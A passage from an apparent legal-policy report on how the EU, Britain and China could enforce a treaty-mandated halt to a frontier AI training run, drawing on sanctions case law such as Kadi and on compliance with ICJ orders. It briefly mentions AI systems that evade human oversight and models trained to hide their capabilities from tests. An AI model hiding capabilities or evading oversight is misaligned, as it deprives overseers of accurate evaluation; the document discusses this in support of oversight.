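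A finding under a treaty would leave British ministers with much less power. The broadest existing power is probably in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations to prohibit an activity. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for instance to human welfare, and must be under way or about to occur. It is doubtful whether a half-trained model that might one day help a poisoner would meet this test. The regulations last for 30 days at most, and they lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. Governments did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

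The government has no bill before Parliament that would fill the gap. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful developers, but the party had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make some regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 also left out an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

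Pressure has grown since then. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in Britain's framework, including insufficient controls on training and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

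Britain's closest equivalent to an AI bill is a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to explore covering AI systems that evade human oversight. They tabled an amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, demand tests of their models and penalise refusal. On that account, the powers apply to a company when an essential service depends on its model, and no such service depends on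 a model still in training.

Another amendment would let ministers order data centres and other critical businesses to stop using a supplier or to disable its equipment. Ministers could do so without publicly naming the supplier, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. This power is also poorly suited to halting training, because it applies to suppliers, and a developer that rents computers is the data centre's customer. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

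On 6 December Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he warned Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. Since the government will not yet require tests, it is unlikely to legislate soon for a halt to AI training.

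### China: broad powers and a thin public record

China's constitution does not settle whether a treaty is domestic law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies treaties and important agreements, while the State Council, China's cabinet, approves many lesser ones. A 1990 law requires ratification when an agreement conflicts with Chinese statutes. A treaty that could shut down a leading company's main project would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

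Some Chinese statutes tell courts to apply treaties in particular fields, such as shipping. For regulatory treaties, China has more often written its own rules. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, for example, and in 2010 the State Council issued a detailed regulation on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 obliges the state to take appropriate measures to carry out its treaties, but forbids doing so in ways that harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. A ministry that wanted a training run to continue could rely on that exception at home, but Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would prevent China from using it as a defence against other states.

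Article 35 of the same law governs how China carries out binding Security Council sanctions. The Foreign Ministry publishes a notice, other ministries and provincial governments take the measures within their fields, and every organisation and individual in China must comply. China used much the same method before the law existed. After the Security Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron and seafood on 5 August 2017, China's commerce ministry and customs service announced the import ban on 14 August, and it took effect the next day. That September, the commerce ministry also ordered joint ventures with North Koreans in China to close within 120 days of a further Security Council resolution. China has therefore shut down businesses on its own territory to carry out a Security Council decision, although these were minor firms with an unpopular partner.

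Without a Security Council decision, regulators would have to use laws written for other purposes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let them suspend a service, but cover only services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that has not reached the public. This leaves nearly the same gap as the EU's AI Act. China's Cybersecurity Law is broader, and lets officials summon the head of a company whose network poses a significant security risk and require the company to remove that risk. Amendments in force since January 2026 brought AI into the law and raised the top fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A leading developer would fear suspension of its business or loss of its licences far more than the fine.

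An official would have to stretch these words to cover a training run that involves no leak or attack. That may be less of an obstacle in China than elsewhere. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review and stopped it from registering new users. Two days later, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, it fined the company 8 billion yuan and withheld some of its findings on national security grounds. If Beijing wanted a training run to stop on 9 April, a summons would probably be enough, and a court would be unlikely to suspend the order.

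But there is no well-documented case of a Chinese regulator ordering a company to stop training a model, and no public example of China halting a strategic technology project because of a finding by an international body's experts. The Didi case is evidence of what the state can do to a company when China's leaders want to act, but not of whether they would want to act on foreign advice.

### Speed, penalties and visibility

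| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis after a Security Council decision | Unanimous foreign policy decision, then a regulation | Order under the 1946 Act, or regulations under the 2018 Act | Foreign Ministry notice, then orders from other ministries |
| Legal basis after a finding under a treaty | AI Act, doubtful before the model is on the market | No clear power | No rule on training as such, but broad security powers |
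| Speed | Four days for Libya, 117 for Iran | Days after a Security Council decision; otherwise a new Act of Parliament | Nine days for the North Korean import ban; perhaps hours for an informal order |
| Main penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | Prison under some past UN orders | Fines, suspension of business, loss of licences |
| What outsiders can see | Published regulations and court judgments, with trade secrets removed | Published orders and debates in Parliament | Formal notices, but often not informal orders |

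China could probably stop a training run sooner than the EU or Britain, but other states would find it hardest to confirm a stop there. They could read the Foreign Ministry's notice, but a telephone instruction to stop, or a later one allowing the company to resume, would leave no written record for them to check. In the EU and Britain, a developer's lawsuit would reveal a good deal, though the proposed British power over suppliers would be partly secret. Legal texts are poor evidence that chips are idle, so a treaty would need inspectors or monitoring hardware in all three places.

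### Passing the law before the finding

Officials can reliably meet a 72-hour deadline only if the law already exists. American drug law obliges an official to issue an order. An AI law passed in advance could go further by making it an offence to continue training a model once the Agency had named it in a finding, without any official having to act.

Britain already has a law of this kind for sanctions. When a Security Council committee adds a person to certain UN lists, that person becomes subject to an asset freeze in Britain under regulations made under the 2018 Act, without a minister's decision. British shipping law also allows regulations to refer to an international convention "as modified from time to time", so that later amendments become domestic law without new regulations. An act on AI could combine the two methods, with a fixed list of capabilities and an automatic duty to stop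 training.

Licensing would be another way to reach developers. The campaign group ControlAI wants a British regulator to license frontier developers before, during and after development. Each licence could require the company to stop training when a finding arrives, so the regulator would be enforcing terms the company had accepted. The group has also drafted a complete statute, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but it would ban the development of superintelligence from the outset.

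EU legislators could amend Article 93 to include a power to order a stop to training after a finding under a named treaty, and amend Article 2(8) to match. These amendments could easily take a year or more to pass. China could extend its procedure for Security Council sanctions to findings under the treaty by adding only a few words to the Foreign Relations Law.

An advance law puts a country's developers at a disadvantage if a rival country does not pass one too. Suppose the United States makes the duty to stop automatic, while China joins the same treaty but leaves the matter to its ministries. A finding against an American model would end the training run within a day. After a finding against a Chinese model, China would have the same international duty, but the notice to the developer might take weeks, and other governments might be unable to tell whether the developer obeyed it. American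 developers would complain, with some justice, that only they were certain to have to stop.

How much this should worry a government depends on what the model can do. A state has its own reasons to stop a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons, because those amateurs may live in its cities and a rival's recklessness doesn't make the state's own model any safer. But a state that stops a model that can carry out AI research may fall permanently behind, because the rival's model could help build its own successor.

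Reynolds made a version of this objection for Britain. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him calling slowing frontier AI "not something any one country could pass a law for". Some evidence supports him. Smith cited research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But those figures concern rules on selling models, and a British law against continuing a dangerous training run in Britain would not restrict access to American models. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* answered a similar objection from another minister by saying that the campaign wants an international agreement, not a halt by Britain alone.

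Legislators could reduce the risk by passing the law now but delaying its start until the rival has an equivalent, though each may then wait for the other. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years some of them still have not. An AI law should therefore name only the one or two states whose absence would defeat its purpose. It should also require evidence that those states can stop a training run in practice, such as a successful inspection, because a published statute is easy to produce.

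A government may also want to suspend its own law if the rival defies a finding. That would be easier to defend for AI research than for biological weapons, where it would mean letting a domestic developer create the same danger a foreign one had. Parliament or Congress could write that distinction into the law, so that a halt over biological weapons would apply whatever the rival did.

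## Court review of binding international decisions after Kadi

A developer can go to court even if a law stops its training run automatically. In Europe, its lawyers would probably start with the Kadi case, the leading precedent on whether domestic judges may review a measure that carries out a binding international decision. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade fighting an asset freeze that the UN Security Council had ordered.

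### From the UN list to the 2013 judgment

In 1999 and 2000, the Security Council ordered all states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, Osama bin Laden and bin Laden's associates. A sanctions committee of the Council's 15 members chose the names. The US Treasury designated Kadi a terrorist on 12 October 2001, and the committee added him to the UN list on 17 October at the US government's request. The EU froze his assets two days later, although nobody had shown him any evidence or given him a hearing.

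Kadi sued that December. In September 2005 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, refused to review the freeze in any depth. The Security Council had left the EU no choice about whose money to freeze, so judging the EU's regulation would have meant indirectly judging the Security Council's decision. The court checked only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and found none.

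The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008 in *Kadi v Council & Commission*. It held that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, including one that carries out a Security Council resolution. The court accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before freezing his assets, because he might have moved the money. But it found that the EU should have given him its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, and almost seven years later the EU still had not. The court annulled the regulation as far as it applied to Kadi and to a Swedish foundation, Al Barakaat. It kept both freezes in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

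The court annulled the EU's regulation without reviewing the Security Council's resolution or finding Kadi innocent. It accepted that the annulment left the resolution's primacy in international law intact. A law journal article, *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P* (2009), interpreted the judgment as putting the EU's basic rights above any international obligation. That is accurate within the EU's legal system, but a member state that released the money would still have breached the UN Charter, whose duties prevail over those in other treaties.

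The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, gave Kadi less than three weeks to reply, and renewed the freeze on 28 November 2008. Kadi sent documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped criminal inquiries into him, and he asked to see the evidence. The Commission had none, because the committee had sent only the summary. The General Court annulled the new measure in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents member governments) and Britain appealed, and 13 other member states supported them.

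In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the European Court of Justice dismissed appeals by the European Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom against the annulment of Kadi's asset freeze. The court held that an authority that freezes a listed person's assets must give specific reasons and examine the person's reply carefully and impartially. If the person sues, the authority must show that at least one reason is true and serious enough to justify the freeze.

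The judges examined each of the UN committee's five reasons for listing Kadi. They found the claim that his Albanian firms had passed money to extremists too vague, because it named no firms, dates or recipients. The other four were specific enough, even one alleging only that terrorists "may have" planned an attack at a bank he partly owned. But the Commission had no evidence to support three of these against his detailed denials. The remaining one, about a man he had hired in 1992, might have justified a freeze in 2002 but was too old to justify renewing it in 2008. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on a sanctions law blog, called this scrutiny of the evidence perhaps the most far-reaching part of the judgment.

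The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, and the EU had followed within days. His assets had been frozen for almost eleven years. He won in court three times, but no EU court released his money while the UN still required the freeze.

### Four cases that took other routes

In 2009 a Canadian federal judge ruled for a man on the UN sanctions list by reading the UN travel ban narrowly. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, was living in Canada's embassy in Khartoum because his government would not give him a passport to fly home. Officials relied partly on the travel ban. In *Abdelrazik v. Canada*, the judge pointed out that the ban does not require a state to keep out its own nationals, and rejected the argument that it prevented Abdelrazik from crossing other countries on the way. He ordered the government to bring Abdelrazik home. He also severely criticised the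 UN's listing procedure, but Canada could obey the order without breaching a UN resolution.

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court objected to ministers acting without Parliament. Ministers had used the United Nations Act 1946 to freeze the assets of people on the UN list, who then had no effective way to challenge their listing in court. The judges held that the Act's general wording did not let ministers remove the basic right to such a challenge. They also struck down a separate order that let the Treasury freeze assets on reasonable suspicion, a wider power than the Security Council had required. The court refused the government's request to delay the ruling's effect. Parliament restored the reasonable-suspicion freezes within two weeks, while an EU regulation still covered people on the UN list. A British halt to AI training would therefore be legally safer under an Act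 of Parliament than under a ministerial order.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, decided *Nada v. Switzerland* in 2012. Youssef Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. Switzerland applied the UN travel ban to him, so for about six years he could hardly leave the enclave. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005, but Switzerland took four years to inform the UN committee that they had done so. The court found that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not used it to protect his private and family life. It therefore did not need to decide whether the UN Charter or the European Convention on Human Rights took precedence.

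In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), Switzerland had much less freedom in how it carried out the Security Council's decision. The Council had ordered states to seize the assets of senior figures from Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Swiss courts checked that Khalaf Al-Dulimi's name was on the list but would not consider whether it belonged there. The European Court of Human Rights held that unless a resolution clearly excludes judicial review, states must assume that it lets their courts check for arbitrariness. It found that Al-Dulimi should have had a genuine chance to show a judge that his listing was arbitrary.

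A trigger finding that names one training run and sets a 72-hour deadline would leave the host state little of the freedom Switzerland had in Nada's case. The developer would do better to rely on *Al-Dulimi* for minimal court review, or on *Kadi* for full review.

### Can one court undo a duty that every state shares?

In its appeal against the General Court's 2010 judgment, the Council of the EU asked the European Court of Justice to abandon its 2008 ruling altogether. The Court recorded the Council's argument that review by EU courts jeopardised the "uniform, unconditional and immediate application" of Security Council resolutions. If EU courts can require proof before they accept a listing, every other country can do the same, each with its own standard. EU members could also have a UN duty to freeze money that an EU court had told them to release.

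This is a serious argument, and the judges did not really refute it. They answered that the EU rests on the rule of law, so no EU measure can escape review. The review did less damage than the governments feared. In 2008 the court gave the EU time to correct its procedure, and the Security Council eventually ended the conflict by taking Kadi off the list.

The objection to court review is stronger for AI training than for asset freezes. If one country unfreezes a suspect's bank account, the suspect's accounts in other countries stay frozen. But a training run usually takes place in one country, so a single judge there could allow it to resume. Review would also affect rivals unequally, because a French judge might lift a halt that a Chinese court would probably leave in place. The French government would then be less sure than the Chinese government that it could keep its promise to stop.

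Removing review altogether would be risky because the body that makes findings can be wrong, and governments on its council might use it against a rival country's company. A government may also refuse to join the treaty if it expects its developers to have no remedy. Independent review by an international panel could address both concerns, and the UN has tried a version of it.

### The UN's Ombudsperson

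When the European Court of Justice ruled in 2008, a listed person could ask the UN committee for removal, but only through what the judges called an essentially diplomatic procedure. The committee did not have to give reasons, and because it decided by consensus, any member could block a removal. In December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine these requests.

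The Ombudsperson's office gained real influence in 2011. Since then, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the sanctions list, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. This is reverse consensus, which the World Trade Organization also uses. A member can still refer the case to the Security Council, where the veto applies, but apparently none has done so.

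The Ombudsperson, former Malaysian chief justice Richard Malanjum, stated in his half-yearly report *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025) that his office had accepted 112 requests for review by that date. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and rejecting 33. The successful requests took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The 69% success rate suggests that the review is more than a formality, though people with weak cases may never apply.

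Petitioners have also learned more about the case against them since 2024, when resolution 2734 entitled them to the Ombudsperson's full report, with only security-sensitive passages removed, whether they win or lose. Before that, the rules promised only a summary. States that supplied information now see the report as soon as the committee does. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, noted that the office had 22 arrangements with governments for access to classified material. The resolution extended the office's mandate to June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

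The office is still not a court, since its recommendation can be rejected for political reasons and it examines whether a listing is justified today, not whether the original decision was lawful. Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, complained that the office lacked institutional autonomy and warned governments not to try to influence its conclusions. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, which the UN's shortage of cash made less secure. The shortage also forced Malanjum to postpone an interview with a petitioner. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign from 1 October.

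Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, described deficiencies in the system in 2012, according to the Charity & Security Network. In 2013, the European Court of Justice concluded that even the improved procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson covers only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on other UN lists must use an administrative contact called the focal point. The Security Council strengthened the focal point in July 2024 but did not give it the Ombudsperson's influence over the outcome.

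The procedure would be far too slow for a training run. The five most recent cases the committee had decided by March 2025 each took 12 to 14 months. At that pace, a developer that applied on 12 April 2027 would have its answer between April and June 2028.

### Whether the finding names the developer

Suppose the developer is French, the finding about biological weapons comes on 9 April, and an EU measure obliges the company to stop training by 12 April. The company's procedural rights depend heavily on whether the measure singles out its model.

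A finding against one named model affects one company individually, much as the freeze affected Kadi. The developer can sue in the General Court and demand reasons specific to its model and a chance to answer them. If France gave the order under French law, the developer would sue in the French courts and rely on similar rights under the European Convention.

If the EU instead banned all training runs above 10²⁶ operations, it would have to explain the rule, but it would not owe each developer a hearing. A company can challenge a general EU act directly only under narrow conditions, and judges give legislators wide discretion over technical and political choices. A general rule is therefore legally safer, but it also stops runs that pose no danger. Drafters could not avoid a hearing by writing a "general" rule that in fact applies to only one data centre, because courts look at a measure's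 substance.

The duty in the treaty clause combines a general rule, which the states write in advance, with a finding by the Agency that applies the rule to one company. The company would have little hope of overturning the rule, so its lawyers would challenge the finding.

### Notice, reasons and secret tests

Under *Kadi*, the authorities could freeze money first and explain afterwards, because a warning would have defeated the freeze. A judge would probably accept an immediate halt to training on the same ground, since a developer with advance warning could copy the half-trained model to a data centre abroad. The argument is weaker if the Agency has been testing the model for weeks with the company's help and the company already knows the results. The authorities must also hear the company before they renew a halt, because the surprise is over by then.

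The Agency's reasons would have to be specific to the model. "The model presents an unacceptable risk" would probably fail for the same reason as the allegation about Kadi's Albanian firms. It would be enough for the Agency to state which saved version it tested, on what date, how the model helped people without training in biology, and how this met the treaty's definition. The Agency would not have to be certain that anyone would build a weapon, since the 2013 judgment allows preventive measures based on suspicion if the facts support the suspicion. Its decision could also stand if the court upheld only one of several reasons.

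The Agency would want to keep parts of its report secret, because the report might contain instructions for making a pathogen, and a developer that had the exact test questions could train its next model to hide its capabilities. Under the 2013 judgment, the authority cannot withhold evidence from the judges on grounds of secrecy. The judges decide whether it has good reasons for keeping the evidence from the developer. If the reasons are good, the judges can have the developer receive a summary instead, and must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the developer could not answer it. If the reasons are poor and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges disregard that evidence.

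A developer would be better placed than Kadi to respond to a summary, because it has the model and can run its own tests. Its results might be better than the Agency's or only more favorable to the developer, so the judges would need an independent expert to assess them.

The EU could still lose in court if the Agency sent it only a conclusion. The Commission was not at fault for failing to produce evidence it had never received, but without that evidence the judges had only the UN's summary to weigh against Kadi's documents. A treaty should therefore oblige the Agency to give its test records to the court that hears the challenge. Court review also limits how conclusive a finding can be in Europe. A law could stop the training automatically on 12 April, but an EU authority that then refused to consider the developer's reply would repeat the Commission's mistake.

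### Proportionality

European judges also ask whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and burdens the person no more than that aim justifies. In 2008 the European Court of Justice found that the fight against terrorism could in principle justify freezing Kadi's property, but that his freeze failed this test because he had had no proper chance to put his case.

The developer could lose even if it had done nothing wrong. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish company, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, which was under UN sanctions. Bosphorus was innocent, but it lost in both European courts because the aim of the sanctions was important enough to justify its losses. A developer that had trained its model carefully and reported the alarming result itself could lose for the same reason.

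The developer's better argument would be that a milder measure would work, such as removing the dangerous biological data and retraining the model from an earlier copy. The authorities would need to answer that argument. They could strengthen their case by letting the company use its chips for other work, much as the asset freeze left room for food, rent and medical bills. The age of the evidence also matters, as it did with the evidence from 1992. A test from April may not justify a halt in September if the developer has since changed the model.

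### Why the halt has to survive until the trial

Whether the halt had any effect would probably depend on interim relief, a court's temporary order while it considers a case. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend an EU measure. To have it suspended, the developer must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and the judge then weighs the interests on both sides. Lost money alone rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A French judge can rule on an alleged violation of a fundamental freedom within 48 hours, so a French order might receive its first court review before the training had stopped.

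If a judge suspended the halt on 20 April, the developer could complete the remaining 57 days of training by 16 June. Kadi's first case took more than six years and his second more than four. Even if the developer's case took only one year and the authorities won, training would have ended ten months before the ruling. The authorities could order the developer to delete the model, but by then the developer might have sold access to it, or someone might have stolen a copy.

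Wrongly keeping the halt in force is usually easier to reverse than wrongly lifting it, because a developer that wins can restart training from its last saved copy. But a halt that lasts a year before trial could ruin a small developer and let a competitor take its market, which would also decide the dispute before the trial. The judge should keep the halt in force only if the trial comes quickly.

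A procedural flaw need not end the halt either. In 2008 the court kept the freeze on Kadi's assets for up to three months after finding it unlawful. Three months would cover the rest of the French training run, so a judge in an AI case should give the Agency days, not months, to correct its procedure. A government cannot count on getting any time, however, because the UK Supreme Court refused to delay the effect of its ruling in *Ahmed*.

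### Compensation

A developer that wins in the EU courts may still recover little compensation. It must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, actual damage, and a direct link between them. In 2014 the General Court awarded an Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, €50,000 for the harm a wrongful listing did to its reputation. The company also sought several million euros for business losses, but the court found that it had not proved them. A developer could document the cost of idle chips more easily than the profits an unfinished model would have made.

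A developer ordered to stop training would have a weaker claim to compensation if everyone had acted lawfully and the finding later proved mistaken. EU law offers almost no compensation for lawful measures of this kind, and international bodies are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts. A treaty could create a fund that pays for idle chips and staff, but not lost profits, when a review panel overturns a finding. This would make halts easier for host states to accept. The Agency should not pay from its own budget, because it might then hesitate to make findings against the largest and most expensive runs.

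### A review panel that national judges could trust

The Agency could write two versions of every finding from the start. The developer would receive one with the reasons, test methods and results, and only the reviewers would see the pathogen details and exact test questions. If officials waited until a lawsuit to do this, they would have to decide what was secret while defending the halt in court.

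An international panel could then review the finding within, say, 14 days of the stop. In the French example, it would rule by 26 April, and a developer that won could finish its training on 22 June, two weeks late. Other international bodies already rule quickly. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has to decide applications for the release of detained ships in about a month, and sports arbitrators at the Olympic Games aim to rule within 24 hours. Retesting a model may take longer than reviewing a ship's documents, so the panel would need its own technical staff and access to the model from the first day.

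The Ombudsperson's experience shows that the panel's members would also need fixed terms and a protected budget, so that a resignation or a cash crisis does not stop the review. They should be able to end a halt themselves, because the European Court of Justice was not satisfied with a procedure that ended in a recommendation to governments.

National courts might defer to a panel like this. In the Bosphorus case, the European Court of Human Rights presumed that Ireland had respected the airline's rights because the EU, whose rules Ireland was carrying out, protected rights to a standard equivalent to the European Convention's. The presumption fails if the protection in a particular case is manifestly deficient. A French judge could apply the same approach to the panel, checking that it was independent, heard the developer and did not decide arbitrarily, without repeating the scientific tests.

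The European Court of Justice might insist on fuller review. In its 2008 Kadi judgment, it gave the weakness of the UN's procedure as one reason for refusing to defer, and a strong panel would remove that reason. But the court also treated review of EU measures as a constitutional guarantee that no treaty can take away. Negotiators can realistically expect, at most, lighter review in the EU. They could reduce the risk from such review by requiring a national court that finds a flaw to send the case back to the panel for a new decision within seven days, with the halt in force until then. A judge could still refuse to follow that clause if the panel had plainly failed to do its job.

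## How states have treated binding rulings

The host state may refuse to carry out a trigger finding even if the finding is binding and no court has set it aside. No international body has ordered a state to halt AI training, so the evidence on compliance comes from orders to stop other things, such as a hunt, a war or a tariff. The three systems with a record long enough to be useful as evidence are the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the tribunals that decide disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

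### Final judgments of the International Court of Justice

Researchers disagree about how often states obey the ICJ, partly because they disagree about what obeying means. Under the definition that the lawyer Colter Paulson used in 2004, which several later writers adopted, the losing state must accept the judgment as final and perform its duties reasonably and in good faith. In *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007), Llamzon applied a looser test, counting a judgment as a success if it reduced tensions and resolved the dispute, even if ministers had denounced it to please voters. By that test, Albania complied in the ICJ's first case, over damage to British warships, although it did not carry out the settlement until 1996, 47 years after the judgment.

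The older counts are mostly favourable. Constanze Schulte examined the 27 judgments up to the end of 2003 that required some action and found the record generally satisfactory, with states openly refusing to comply in only four cases. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams put compliance at about two-thirds in 2004, and in 2014 Joan Donoghue, then an ICJ judge, estimated it at three-quarters. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that Paulson found full compliance with 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987 but only 60% from then until 2004, which suggests a decline.

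A newer count is less favourable. In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb looked at 20 final judgments from about the past decade. Five imposed no duty, and two are left unclassified. Of the other 13, states complied fully with five (38%), partly with four and not at all with four, so they complied at least partly with nine (69%).

With so few cases, reclassifying one moves these rates by several points, and some of the classifications may not last. Webb counted Uganda as fully compliant after it had paid the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Webb also counted Thailand and Cambodia as compliant over the land around a disputed temple, but their soldiers fought in that area again in 2025. A state can also resist a ruling at first and comply later. Nigeria contested a 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, then agreed in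 2006 to hand it over.

Most of these judgments settled a border or a sum of money, and a government can accept either without abandoning a project of its own. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, studied merits judgments since 1986 and gave four reasons for compliance: the country's need for a definitive solution, foreign pressure, domestic politics and the content of the judgment. Llamzon wrote that a ruling lets ministers blame a foreign court for a concession they could not have made on their own. A government that privately wanted a training run to stop might welcome a trigger finding for the same reason.

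A government that wants to comply with a ruling can still be blocked by domestic courts. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to carry out the judgment, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to give the ruling effect because doing so would leave the victims without a remedy. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy set up a compensation fund the next day. President Bush had likewise tried and failed to make Texas obey the ICJ in Medellín's case.

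### Orders that cannot wait for the judgment

A halt to training would resemble an interim order more than a final judgment, because it would have to take effect while the evidence is still disputed. The ICJ's interim orders, called provisional measures, preserve the parties' rights until the court gives judgment. States have obeyed these orders much less often than final judgments.

For decades lawyers disagreed about whether the ICJ's provisional measures were binding, since the English text of the court's Statute is vague on the point. On 3 March 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter LaGrand, a German on death row in Arizona, alive until the court had decided Germany's case. Arizona executed him that evening. In its *LaGrand* judgment of June 2001, the court held that provisional measures are binding and that the United States had breached the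 1999 order.

States have still failed to comply substantively in around half of cases since 2001, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Garay and colleagues cited a 2023 estimate that compliance was also near 50% and falling as the court took on more contentious disputes. Because the mix of cases changed, these rates can't show how the *LaGrand* ruling affected states' behaviour.

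States have complied every time the ICJ has ordered them to report on what they have done. In 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar filed twelve reports, but attacks on the Rohingya continued while it was reporting. The ICJ published the reports in January 2026, and with The Gambia's observations they run to almost 1,600 pages. A host state could likewise send the Agency reports on time about a training run that it did not intend to stop. Publication would help, because outside experts could check the reports. Since February 2026, the ICJ's rules have required it to publish such reports unless a party objects and the court decides otherwise.

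Ukraine filed its case against Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, and on 16 March the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order, and the war went on. Gapsa (2022) noted that the court had not asked Russia for reports, perhaps because it expected Russia to disobey. In February 2024 the ICJ found that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim about the use of force. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argued that the duty to suspend operations probably ended with that judgment. If so, Russia no longer had to obey an order it had ignored for nearly two years, although other rules of international law still forbade the invasion.

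In South Africa's case over Gaza, the ICJ issued three orders against Israel between January and May 2024. The last, issued 14 days after the request, told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah "which may inflict" living conditions that could destroy the Palestinian group there. Israel took this to prohibit only operations that would have that effect, insisted that its own did not, and continued. Several judges also thought the order allowed some operations. Garay and colleagues concluded that Israel had complied with none of the three orders. An order to halt training "which may" create a dangerous capability would give a host state the same argument. Colombia also read a ruling narrowly after the ICJ told it in 2022 to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Its representatives pointed out that the court had not ordered its navy to leave.

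Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, argued that the first Gaza order could work through other governments, such as by strengthening lawsuits against arms exports. A week after the article appeared, a Dutch appeals court ordered a stop to exports of fighter-jet parts to Israel, though it relied mainly on arms-export rules. If a state defied an order to halt AI training, foreign courts and ministers might similarly have grounds to cut off its supply of chips. Small and medium-sized states can also defy the ICJ. In May 2025, the ICJ ordered Venezuela not to hold elections in territory that Guyana administers, and Venezuela "categorically" rejected the order (Magliveras, 2025).

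The ICJ itself has changed since its *LaGrand* judgment in 2001. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) compares requests for provisional measures before and after the judgment. In cases with a request, the average number of measures sought rose from 2.8 to 5.9. In disputes that involved neither fighting nor a threat to life, the chance that the court would refuse a measure rose by about 30 percentage points, and the chance that it would grant one in full fell by about 15. The study cannot prove that *LaGrand* caused this, but judges had said publicly that binding orders called for more caution. An agency whose findings stop training runs might become more cautious too. It would be more likely to act boldly over biological weapons, where lives are plainly at risk, than over automated AI research.

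### The whaling programme that Japan replaced

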